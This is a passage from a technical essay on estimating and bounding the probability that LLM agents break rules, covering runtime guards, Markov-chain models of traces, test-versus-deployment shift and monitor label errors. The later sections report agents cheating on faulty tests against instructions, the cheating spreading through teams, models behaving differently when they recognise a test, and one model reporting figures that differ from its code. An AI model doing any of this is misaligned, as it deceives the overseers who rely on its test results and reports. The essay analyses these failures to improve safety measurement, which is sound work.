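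Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, intervenes earlier, while the language model is still writing the tool call. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model retry until the call complies or the model reaches a retry limit. With open models, Agent-C can do this partway through a call. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of completed tasks from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

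These gains suggest that blocking can help an agent that would otherwise have gone wrong. However, the study counts a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. If the unguarded agent finished a task by breaking a rule, that task already counts as a failure, so the comparison can't show how often the guard prevented this. A company that cares about both finishing tasks and following rules would need to measure them separately.

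## Whether agent traces behave like a finite Markov chain

Learning a chain from logs works only if the agent moves between the chosen states like a Markov chain, as Wang and Sun acknowledge for ProbGuard. Bounding every chain consistent with the logs relies on the same assumption, but counting whole runs and blocking single actions do not. If the assumption is false, an analyst may learn little more from the logs than the share of runs that broke the rule.

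### How merging states hides the past

To learn a Markov chain, analysts merge the agent's many situations into a few states. The merged states still form a Markov chain if all the situations in a group have the same total probability of moving into each of the other groups. If these probabilities differ, the agent's past contains information about which situation it is in, and the next state no longer depends only on the present one.

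Suppose a company gives its agent equal numbers of safe and risky tasks. The agent never breaks the rule on a safe task. On a risky task, it breaks the rule with probability 0.2 at each step until it has done so. Each log covers ten steps and does not record the kind of task. The analyst therefore has to merge "safe task" and "risky task" into one state, "no violation yet", although the chance of a violation at the next step is 0 on a safe task and 0.2 on a risky one.

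To estimate a single transition rate, the analyst divides the number of violations by the number of steps that began without one. A risky task leads to a violation within ten steps with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.893, and contributes 4.463 such steps on average. A safe task contributes all ten. The pooled rate is therefore

0.893 / (4.463 + 10) ≈ 0.062.

| Horizon | Prediction from the pooled rate | True violation probability |
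|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.062 | 0.100 |
| 10 steps | 0.471 | 0.446 |
| 50 steps | 0.959 | 0.500 |

The prediction is nearly right at ten steps, the length of the logs. It is too low for the first step, when half of the tasks are risky, and far too high at fifty steps, because by then almost every risky task has led to a violation and the remaining tasks are safe. Collecting more ten-step logs would not correct these errors, since the estimate would just converge to 0.062.

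The pooled chain also gives inaccurate predictions for runs in progress. After ten steps without a violation, only 9.7% of the remaining runs are on risky tasks, and the chance of a violation in the next ten steps is 0.087. The pooled chain still predicts 0.471, because it has no record of the first ten steps.

### Why a language model has no small exact chain

A language model that reads a limited amount of text can be described exactly as a finite Markov chain. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the model's current input text. Each step adds one token and, once the text has reached its maximum length, removes the oldest. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a maximum length of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues count about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions between states. An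 agent's states would also have to include the contents of the mailboxes, files and notes that the agent can look up again.

A smaller chain might give every trace of labels the right probability, because many different texts lead to the same behaviour. But if the analyst wants to determine the state from the trace, two histories can share a state only if every possible continuation has the same probability after both. Suppose an agent that needs help always asks a colleague it has not asked before, and the labels record whom it asks. With 20 colleagues, the chain needs 2²⁰ states, more than a million, because it needs one for each set of colleagues already asked. A language model's next action can depend on any earlier step, so there is no general reason to expect a small exact chain.

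*What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (Borenstein, Svete and colleagues, 2024) reviews the relevant proofs. Recurrent neural networks, an older design that updates a fixed-size memory after each token, can represent exactly the same distributions as deterministic automata with probabilities on their moves, if that memory has finite precision. Borenstein and colleagues know of no equally complete result for transformers. Even for recurrent networks, the theorem guarantees that a matching automaton exists but not that it is small enough to use.

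### Rates that depend on the step

Analysts can get the right violation probability for any agent, with or without memory, if they estimate separate transition rates for each step. Write p_t(q) for the probability that the monitor is in state *q* after *t* steps, and a_t(q, q′) for the probability that a run in *q* after *t* steps is in *q′* one step later. By the law of total probability,

p_{t+1}(q′) = Σ_q p_t(q) · a_t(q, q′).

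This equation holds for every random process, so applying it *H* times from the monitor's first state gives the exact violation probability at horizon *H*. In the mixed-task example, the violation rate falls from 0.100 at the first step to 0.089 at the second and 0.024 at the tenth. Together, the ten rates give the correct violation probability of 0.446.

However, the calculation only reproduces what the analyst could have counted directly. Suppose there are *n* complete logs, of which n_t(q) are in state *q* after *t* steps, and n_t(q, q′) of those are in *q′* one step later. Putting the observed shares into the equation gives

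Σ_q (n_t(q) / n) · (n_t(q, q′) / n_t(q)) = Σ_q n_t(q, q′) / n = n_{t+1}(q′) / n,

which is the share of logs in *q′* after *t* + 1 steps. Medical statisticians use the same calculation, the *Aalen–Johansen estimator*, for patients who move between states such as healthy, ill and dead. Niessl, Allignol and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating state occupation and transition probabilities in non-Markov multi-state models*, cite a 1993 proof that with complete observations it always equals the observed share, even if the process is not Markov.

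The estimator is more useful when some logs end early. It still approaches the true probabilities as the number of logs grows, provided those logs end early for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour. If a guard stopped some runs because they looked dangerous, this condition fails and the estimate can be wrong. Mao (2026), in *Aalen-Johansen as an augmented IPCW estimator*, explains why the estimator needs no Markov assumption. The estimate always equals a weighted count of the runs whose outcome is known, plus a correction that averages out to zero in large samples. In Mao's simulations, a weighted count without the correction had up to 34% more variance.

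Ten-step logs contain no rates after the tenth step, so an analyst who wants a figure for fifty steps has to make an assumption about the later rates. In the mixed-task example, assuming that the rate stays at its tenth-step value of 0.024 gives a violation probability of 0.79 at fifty steps, compared with the true value of 0.5.

Step-dependent rates can also give the wrong violation probability for a run in progress, even at steps the logs cover. Suppose half of an agent's runs produce the labels confidential read, approval, confidential read, external send, and the other half produce four steps of ordinary work. The office monitor passes through "pending", "clear", "pending" and "violation" in the first half, and stays in "clear" in the second. After two steps every run is in "clear", and half of them move to "pending" next. The rates therefore give the correct overall violation probability,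 0.5. But they also give 0.5 for every run after its first step, when the runs in "pending" are certain to end in a violation and the runs in "clear" are certain not to.

A remedy called *landmarking* re-estimates the rates using only the logs that were in the given state at the given step. Niessl and colleagues extend it to studies that some patients join late. In this example, landmarking gives the correct answers, 1 and 0, after the first step. After the second step it gives 0.5 for every run, because all the logs are then in "clear". The labels so far determine what will happen, but the monitor's state does not record them.

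An analyst can therefore estimate the overall probability of a violation within the length of the logs without the Markov assumption. The assumption matters for predicting over a longer horizon or judging the risk of a run in progress.

### Evidence from conversations and agents

Conversations with language models show some memory beyond the latest turn. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) recorded whether each of a model's answers showed a particular behaviour, such as a refusal or a factual error, and treated each conversation as a two-state chain. On one set of harmful requests, three open models refused 90% of the time after a refusal but 33% after a non-refusal.

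The researchers then compared conversations that differed only in whether the behaviour had appeared two or three turns earlier. These earlier turns had a much smaller effect than the latest turn, but it was still positive, so a chain whose state includes only the latest turn leaves out relevant information. When they shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones were unrelated, the persistence largely disappeared. Transition rates estimated from conversations about one topic may therefore be wrong for conversations that change topic. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, Simhi and colleagues measured only the effect of the latest turn.

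*SafetyDrift* tests the assumption on 357 traces of an agent that used Claude Sonnet to carry out 40 tasks in a simulated environment. After each step, a program assigns the run one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has seen so far, the most powerful tool it has used so far, and whether its actions can be undone. Because the first two factors cover all earlier steps, the level already summarises part of the history.

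A model that used only the current level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding a third raised it to 83.6%. A chi-squared test also rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. The 75.3% is less impressive than it looks. In the published transition matrix, the most likely next level is always the current one, so a model that picks the most likely next level would always predict no change.

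Yet a monitor that remembered two levels detected no more violations than a monitor that remembered one. Both caught 94.7% of the violating runs and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the others. *SafetyDrift* concludes that the extra memory has no practical benefit. The test set was small, with 38 violating runs and 34 others, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. A more serious problem is that both monitors were told the type of task, and the types differ enormously:

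| Task type | Traces | Traces with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 (3%) |
| System administration | 90 | 4 (4%) |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 (100%) |

A rule that flags every data handling or communication task at the start, and no others, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) in the full set of traces. It would raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 other runs (11.7%). This is about as good as either monitor, and the rule doesn't use a chain. The detection rates are therefore poor evidence that the agent's risk levels follow a first-order Markov chain, although a chain might still help with deciding when to intervene.

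Pooling the task types produces the same kind of error as in the mixed-task example. In the pooled chain, a run at the "mild" level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, while a run at the supposedly more dangerous "critical" level has a 29.5% chance. According to *SafetyDrift*, this happens because "mild" runs come disproportionately from the task types with the most violations. Within each type, higher levels do carry more risk.

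*SafetyDrift* claims that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody supervises it. This follows from the design of the fitted chain, which has no state for a finished task and can reach "violated" from every level. An eventual violation is therefore certain in the chain, as it was for the office agent that never finishes. But in the data, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation, including all but six of the 157 debugging and administration runs. *SafetyDrift* says that the claim concerns agents operating indefinitely, and that the relevant figure in practice is the probability of a violation within the task's expected length.

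The pooling error remains over a finite horizon. With the rounded probabilities in the published matrix, a run that starts at "safe" has a 27% chance of a violation within five steps and a 98% chance within fifty. But in the separate chains for debugging and administration, the risk is below 5% over any five steps, and therefore below 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over fifty. These tasks make up 44% of the traces, so even if all the remaining runs led to a violation, the overall probability within fifty steps would be at most 74%.

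### Tests for detecting a bad chain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes two tests that analysts can apply before they trust a learned chain. One compares how long successful runs actually took with the times predicted by the chain. The other compares the chain with a second-order model, in which the next state depends on the latest two. Write ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the logarithms of the probabilities that the first-order and second-order models give to the data, and k₁ and k₂ for their numbers of free parameters. The first-order chain passes if

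2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) > 0.

The researchers generated 15 sets of traces from a process with second-order memory. The timing test did not reject the first-order chain for any of them. A comparison of the models' *Akaike information criterion*, which penalises extra parameters, rejected it for all 15.

In the mixed-task example, comparing models would be the weaker test. Until a violation occurs, the latest two states are the same for both kinds of task, so a second-order model fits hardly any better. The timing of violations would expose the problem, because 66% of those that occur within ten steps happen in the first four, while the pooled chain predicts 48%. An analyst should therefore use both tests.

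Running each task twice is another useful check. In the mixed-task example, 55.4% of runs have no violation within ten steps. If repeated runs of a task were independent draws from one chain, both runs would be free of violations for 0.554², or 30.7%, of the tasks. The actual share is 50.6%, because the safe tasks have no violations in either run. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves the general result for success rates that repeated runs sharing a hidden condition are at least as likely to all succeed as they would be if they were independent. A large gap between the actual share and the share expected under independence suggests that one chain does not fit all the tasks.

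TraceToChain, the program from *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, passed the two model tests on all seven of the paper's main datasets, whose traces the researchers had generated from Markov chains. For each dataset, they fitted a chain to 200 traces and compared it with 200 others. The predicted probability of success by a given step was never off by more than 0.053. The results show that the program can recover a chain when one exists, but the paper states that they do not prove that the traces of working agents are Markov. Tests on traces from real agent benchmarks are still to come.

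The evidence is more favourable for the internal states of reasoning models. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, recorded models' internal activations at the end of each sentence while the models solved mathematics problems and answered general questions. They sorted the activations into a small number of hidden regimes. If these regimes follow a Markov chain, squaring the matrix of one-step transition probabilities should give the matrix of two-step probabilities. In models trained for reasoning, the two matrices agreed more closely than they did after the researchers shuffled the sequences. In a separate comparison, first-order memory scored better than second-order memory in the large majority of runs.

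This result might be partly due to the method, which assumes a Markov chain when it assigns activations to regimes. Harrasse and colleagues also make no claim about tool use or agents. Even if an agent's internal regimes formed a small Markov chain, its labels might not. The labels would be the output of a hidden Markov model, in which older labels can still help identify the current regime.

### Longer memory and separate task types

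If a chain fails these tests, an analyst can give it a longer memory, but the number of states grows quickly. With five labels, remembering the latest ten takes almost ten million states, most of which would appear rarely or never in the logs. Longer memory also fails if the useful information is older than the memory or absent from the labels. In the mixed-task example, runs without a violation have the same recent labels for both kinds of task.

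Fitting a separate chain for each type of task solves that problem exactly. One chain has a violation rate of 0 and the other has a rate of 0.2, and averaging their predictions gives the correct probabilities at every horizon. But the analyst has to know the task type when the run starts. *SafetyDrift* points out that a monitor will miss more violations if it mistakes a communication task for system administration. Each chain also has less data. Only two of the 67 traces for the paper's debugging tasks contain a violation, and a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate extends to about 10%.

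Separate chains do not make long-range predictions reliable either. Suppose the tasks assumed to be safe actually lead to a violation with probability 0.001 per step. The overall probability of a violation within ten steps would rise only from 0.446 to 0.451, and an analyst would need a very large number of logs to notice the difference. The probability within 5,000 steps, however, would rise from 0.5 to 0.997.

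### Hidden Markov surrogates

If nobody has recorded the type of task, a hidden Markov model can represent it. For the mixed-task example, the model needs one hidden state for safe tasks, one for risky tasks and one for runs that have broken the rule. It gives the correct probability of a violation at every horizon. After ten steps without a violation, the model lowers the probability that the task is risky from 50% to 9.7%, which gives the correct risk of 0.087 for the next ten steps.

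Researchers have also used hidden Markov models as simpler substitutes (*surrogates*) for language models. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) present Ctrl-G, a system that makes a language model's output satisfy a deterministic finite automaton. They sample text from the language model, train a hidden Markov model on it, and combine the hidden Markov model with the automaton.

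The calculation works backwards from the end of the text. Let β_t(z, q) be the probability that the automaton will accept the complete text of *n* tokens, given that after *t* tokens the hidden state is *z* and the automaton is in state *q*. After the last token, this is 1 if *q* is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Before that,

β_t(z, q) = Σ_{z′} P(z′ | z) · Σ_x P(x | z′) · β_{t+1}(z′, δ(q, x)),

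where *x* ranges over the possible next tokens. This is the product chain calculation again, with hidden states in place of visible ones. Its cost grows in proportion to n · m · h² for an automaton with *m* transitions and a model with *h* hidden states. Computing the same probability for the language model itself would mean adding up exponentially many continuations.

Ctrl-G steers the language model by multiplying the model's probability for each possible next token by the surrogate's probability that the text will go on to satisfy the automaton. On a benchmark that requires a sentence containing certain words, every sentence that a version of GPT-2 produced this way met the requirement.

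That success does not require an accurate surrogate. If a token would make it impossible to satisfy the automaton, the surrogate's probability of satisfying it is zero, and the language model cannot choose that token. A poor surrogate can make the text clumsy, but the text will still satisfy the automaton. An estimated violation probability, however, does depend on the surrogate's accuracy. If an analyst trained a hidden Markov model on an agent's traces and combined it with the office monitor, the computed probability would be exact for the hidden Markov model, but its error for the agent would be unknown.

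*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) introduces a newer system, NFA-LM, that extends this method to nondeterministic automata. Such automata can cause double counting, so NFA-LM puts the states in a fixed order and counts each continuation only through the first state from which the automaton could accept it. No efficient exact method is known for this counting, so NFA-LM samples continuations and estimates the probability to within a chosen relative error, with a chosen confidence. The guarantee is for the hidden Markov model's probability, and Sun and Meel have to assume that the hidden Markov model is close to the language model.

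For a violation probability, we can work out how close the surrogate would have to be. Training a hidden Markov model on samples aims to reduce its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the original system, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the divergence over whole traces is *D*, measured with natural logarithms, *Pinsker's inequality* implies that

error in the violation probability ≤ √(D / 2).

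To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, *D* must be at most 0.0002 for a whole trace. Borenstein and colleagues could estimate this divergence because they trained networks to imitate small automata whose probabilities they knew. For an agent, the analyst would need the probability of each trace of labels, which means adding up the probabilities of all the texts and replies that could have produced it. Counting violations in repeated runs gives an error bound without this calculation for any horizon short enough to test.

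## Whether test traces and their labels represent deployment

Counting violations in repeated runs works for an agent with any kind of memory, but the count applies only to the test conditions. To use it as a forecast, a company has to assume that deployed runs come from the same distribution as the test runs and that the labels match what the agent did. Every estimate of a violation probability relies on both assumptions, whether or not it uses a Markov chain.

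A monitor that blocks every external send while a read is pending will do so however unusual the run is, provided the labels are correct. If an external send is labelled "work", the monitor cannot block it.

### How far a change in conditions can move the estimate

The *total variation distance* between two distributions over traces is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of traces. If P is the distribution in the test and Q is the distribution in deployment, the distance is

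d = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ_w |P(w) − Q(w)|.

The traces that break the office rule form one such set, so

|Q(violation) − P(violation)| ≤ d.

If the agent breaks the rule in 1% of test runs and the distance d is 0.05, the violation probability in deployment is between 0 and 6%. The distance alone gives no tighter bound, because all of the shifted probability could move from harmless traces to violating ones.

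Small differences at each step add up. Suppose that after any given history, the distributions of the next label in the test and in deployment are at most ε apart. We can pair test runs with deployed runs so that a pair agrees for all *H* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ, which means d is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. With ε = 0.001 and 200 steps, the bound is about 0.18. A difference too small to notice at any one step could therefore raise the violation probability from 1% to 19%.

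Analysts can rarely measure *d* because there are too many possible traces, but any monitor gives a lower bound on it. If 20% of test runs and 35% of deployed runs contain a confidential read, *d* is at least 0.15. Equal frequencies would not show that *d* is small, because the runs might differ in some other way.

### Agents that see other agents' work

A small change in what an agent reads can greatly change its behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that passed the faulty test.

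When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The model and the rule were the same throughout, but the distance between the traces of agents working alone and those of agents who had seen an accepted cheat must be at least 0.94 − 0.07 = 0.87.

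A company that tested only single agents would have estimated a rate of 7%. If a share *s* of its deployed agents saw an accepted cheat and the rest behaved as they did alone, the true rate would be 0.07 + 0.87*s*. That is 16% if one agent in ten sees a cheat, and about 50% if half do.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. Some agents cheated even with no cheating teammate. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

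The effect was not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the 94% rate should not be used to predict how office agents will behave. The result is still strong evidence that tests of single agents can miss a failure that is common in teams.

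The assumption that runs are independent also fails for teams of agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A single network therefore provides much less information than 256 separate runs. To use the earlier formulas for the number of runs, an analyst should count each network as one run.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also notice that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. This measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they act on that recognition.

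A model can distinguish tests from real conversations almost perfectly. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, but nearly 100% of the material from traditional tests. The distance between the two is therefore about 0.95. A model with this ability could in principle obey every rule in traditional tests and break one in most real conversations, and more tests of the same kind would never reveal it.

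The evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, in which reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions, and a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which such reasoning had little effect on open models. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note announcing a test greatly reduced how much models' own values biased their answers, for almost all the models shown.

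*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that told the model the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. For Fable 5.2, an estimate made with the line present would have been about five times too low for the same task without it. The experiment covered a single environment, and peralice calls the result tentative.

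Tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its performance in opposite directions. Because the error can go either way, a company cannot correct for agents recognizing tests by adding a fixed safety margin.

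Developers do not always publish how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect on the model's behaviour. Even if the judge found every such case and nothing else differed in real use, the rate of a given violation in real use could differ from the audit rate by up to 43 percentage points.

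Some tests may be impossible to disguise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models are probably not yet used for. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect that such a task is a test.

### Realistic tests, new estimates and stated limits

For more ordinary tasks, developers can build tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with a new model, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replays as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations. Half of the forecasts of behaviour rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least that factor, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. But overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

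Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools have to respond realistically. OpenAI had a second language model imitate the tools for 120,000 coding runs and used a classifier to distinguish imitated runs from real ones. With access to the original files and past tool responses, the imitation fooled the classifier 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the replays still come from earlier users' work with an earlier model.

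Once the agent is deployed, a company can run the monitor on a random sample of its traces. This gives an estimate for deployment itself, but only for the period sampled. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

The company can use a drift test to detect when its old estimate no longer holds. Suppose it estimated from tests that the violation probability is at most 1%. It starts a running total at 1, then multiplies it by 5 after each deployed run that breaks the rule and by 0.95/0.99 after each run that does not. If the violation probability is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.95/0.99 = 1. As in the betting test for certificates, an alarm that goes off when the total reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever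 going off falsely. If the violation probability is actually 5%, the total reaches 20 after between 73 and 112 runs on average, by which time the agent has broken the rule about five times.

The drift test has to use real runs, because repeating a fixed set of test questions will miss a change that appears only outside tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method.

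Before release, a company can state how large a shift its claim allows for. For rare violations, a limit on ratios is more useful than total variation distance. If no trace is more than Γ times as likely in deployment as in the test, then

Q(violation) ≤ Γ · P(violation).

With Γ = 5, the earlier limit of about 1% after 300 test runs without a violation becomes about 5% for deployment. The claim is sound, but the value of Γ is a judgement. A factor of 5 would have covered Fable 5.2's rise from 7% to 34%, but not the rise from 7% to 94% in Vaid's teams.

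### How wrong labels distort the estimate

Wrong labels give the wrong answer even with a perfect sample of deployed runs. A classifier might fail to recognise a confidential record, or a script might upload a file without the upload being identified as an external send. For the office agent from the exact calculation, the table gives the share of runs in which the monitor would report a violation if errors of each kind occurred independently.

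| Label error | Reported violation probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.405 |
| 20% of confidential reads labelled "work" | 0.364 |
| 20% of external sends labelled "work" | 0.372 |
| 5% of work steps labelled "approval" | 0.388 |
| 5% of work steps labelled "confidential read" | 0.442 |
| 20% of reads labelled "work" and 5% of work steps labelled "confidential read" | 0.411 |

When the monitor misses a fifth of the reads, the figure falls by only a tenth, because the agent often reads another record later and the monitor detects that one. In the last row, missed and false reads nearly cancel out, so the total looks right even though the monitor misclassifies many individual runs. More runs would not correct any of these figures.

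False labels matter most when violations are rare. Let *p* be the true violation probability, *a* the share of violating runs that the monitor misses, and *b* the share of harmless runs that it flags. The monitor then reports violations in a share

(1 − a)p + b(1 − p)

of runs. If *p* is 0.1%, *a* is 10% and *b* is 1%, the result is about 1.1%, eleven times the truth. An analyst who knows *a* and *b* can solve for *p*. But if the analyst knows only that *b* is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the corrected figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.66%.

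Wrong labels also undermine blocking. Suppose a monitor blocks unapproved sends but misses 20% of confidential reads, and the agent goes back to work after each blocked send. The equations then give a true violation probability of 2/27, or about 7%. That is far below 40%, but the monitor's log would contain no violations.

Labels that rely on the agent's own account are especially risky. When peralice looked at runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, it turned out that Fable 5.2 had reported numbers that differed from those in its code, although the grader had at first seemed faulty. The record must also be complete and protected from tampering, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, found little reporting of such protection in the agent systems they surveyed.

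### Detectors whose errors are related

A detector often produces a probability, such as a 45% chance that a message contains secret information. The simplest way to turn this into a label is to set a threshold. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is about to send out text based on two messages, whose probabilities of containing a secret are 0.45 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 labels both messages harmless. But the chance that at least one contains a secret is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they never both contain one.

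Assuming that failures are independent can make a risk look smaller than it is. If a tool for removing personal data fails 10% of the time and its failures are independent, two passes would both fail only 1% of the time. But if the tool fails because it does not recognise a certain kind of data, the second pass fails whenever the first does, and the risk is still 10%.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore compute the highest violation probability over every possible relationship between the errors. In their main example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it outside the company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the removal fails with probability 0.1.

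File A is still sensitive after the removal only if it was sensitive before and the removal failed. The probability of both is at most the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.1. The combined file is sensitive if either part is, so the probability that it is sensitive is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If these events were independent, the probability would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. A guard that blocks at a risk of 30% would stop the send if it used the bound of 0.3 and allow it if it used 0.272.

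Computing the exact worst case for a longer run requires a variable for every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact. The faster method keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. It allows some sets of probabilities that no joint distribution could produce, so it may overstate the worst case but never understates it. Engineers can tighten the bound by specifying which errors they know are independent, tend to occur together, or tend to occur apart.

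The researchers tested the method on recorded agent runs. A run counted as risky if its exact worst-case probability of a leak was above a limit. These are the results for a limit of 50%:

| Method | Risky runs blocked, terminal commands | Risky runs blocked, tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all relationships | 100% | 100% |
| Independent errors | 70% | 92% |
| Threshold for each fact | 70% | 95% |

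The worst-case method blocked no other runs at this limit and took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run on average. Part of the gap between the methods comes from how the independent method chose its error rates, not from independence. It picked each rate at random from its allowed range, and when it used the top of each range instead, it blocked 83% of the risky terminal runs.

These tests used random error rates for the detectors. They also left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact answer took too long to compute. The results show that the method approximates the worst case well, but they don't measure what share of real leaks it prevents. The worst case also becomes uninformative in long runs. If an agent combines 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that at least one is sensitive is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are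 independent.

Engineers would measure each detector's real error rates on documents with known answers. Blocking then does depend on the first assumption, because the documents in deployment must resemble the test documents. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot influence the detectors' errors. An attacker who words a secret so that the detector misses it would break that assumption, and the bound would no longer hold.

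### Rules that no finite-state monitor can express

Even with correct labels, no finite-state monitor can check some rules on runs of unlimited length. One such rule is that the agent must never have made more external sends than it has received approvals. Among the n + 1 traces that consist of 0 to *n* approvals, at least two must leave a monitor with *n* states in the same state. If these two traces have *i* and *j* approvals, with *i* less than *j*, then after i + 1 sends the first run has broken the rule and the second has not, but the monitor gives the same verdict on both. Over a horizon of 200 steps, 202 states are enough, one for each possible surplus of approvals from 0 to 200 and one for a violation.

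A monitor also cannot distinguish messages by meaning unless their labels record the difference. In the office monitor, a harmless greeting and a summary of a secret contract are both labeled "external send". SafetyDrift's tool-based risk levels have the same limitation. Paduraru and colleagues propose splitting an agent's answer into claims and having a verifier check each one against the evidence in the trace. If the trace records the verifier's decision as a label, a finite automaton can enforce a rule such as "never act on an unsupported claim". The verifier may be a language model, and its mistakes become label errors.

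Other rules, called *hyperproperties*, compare runs. For example, a company might require its agent to treat two customers alike if they differ only in nationality. Approving one customer's refund and refusing the other's may each be acceptable alone, so the problem is visible only when the two runs are compared. The requirement that an agent behave the same whether or not it recognises a test is also a hyperproperty, so no monitor that reads one trace at a time can check it.

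An analyst with a test copy of the agent can run the same task twice under different conditions and give a monitor the labels in pairs, one from each run. The five office labels make 25 possible pairs. An agent's choices are partly random, so one mismatch proves little. The analyst has to compare rates over many runs, as peralice did with and without the line about a benchmark.
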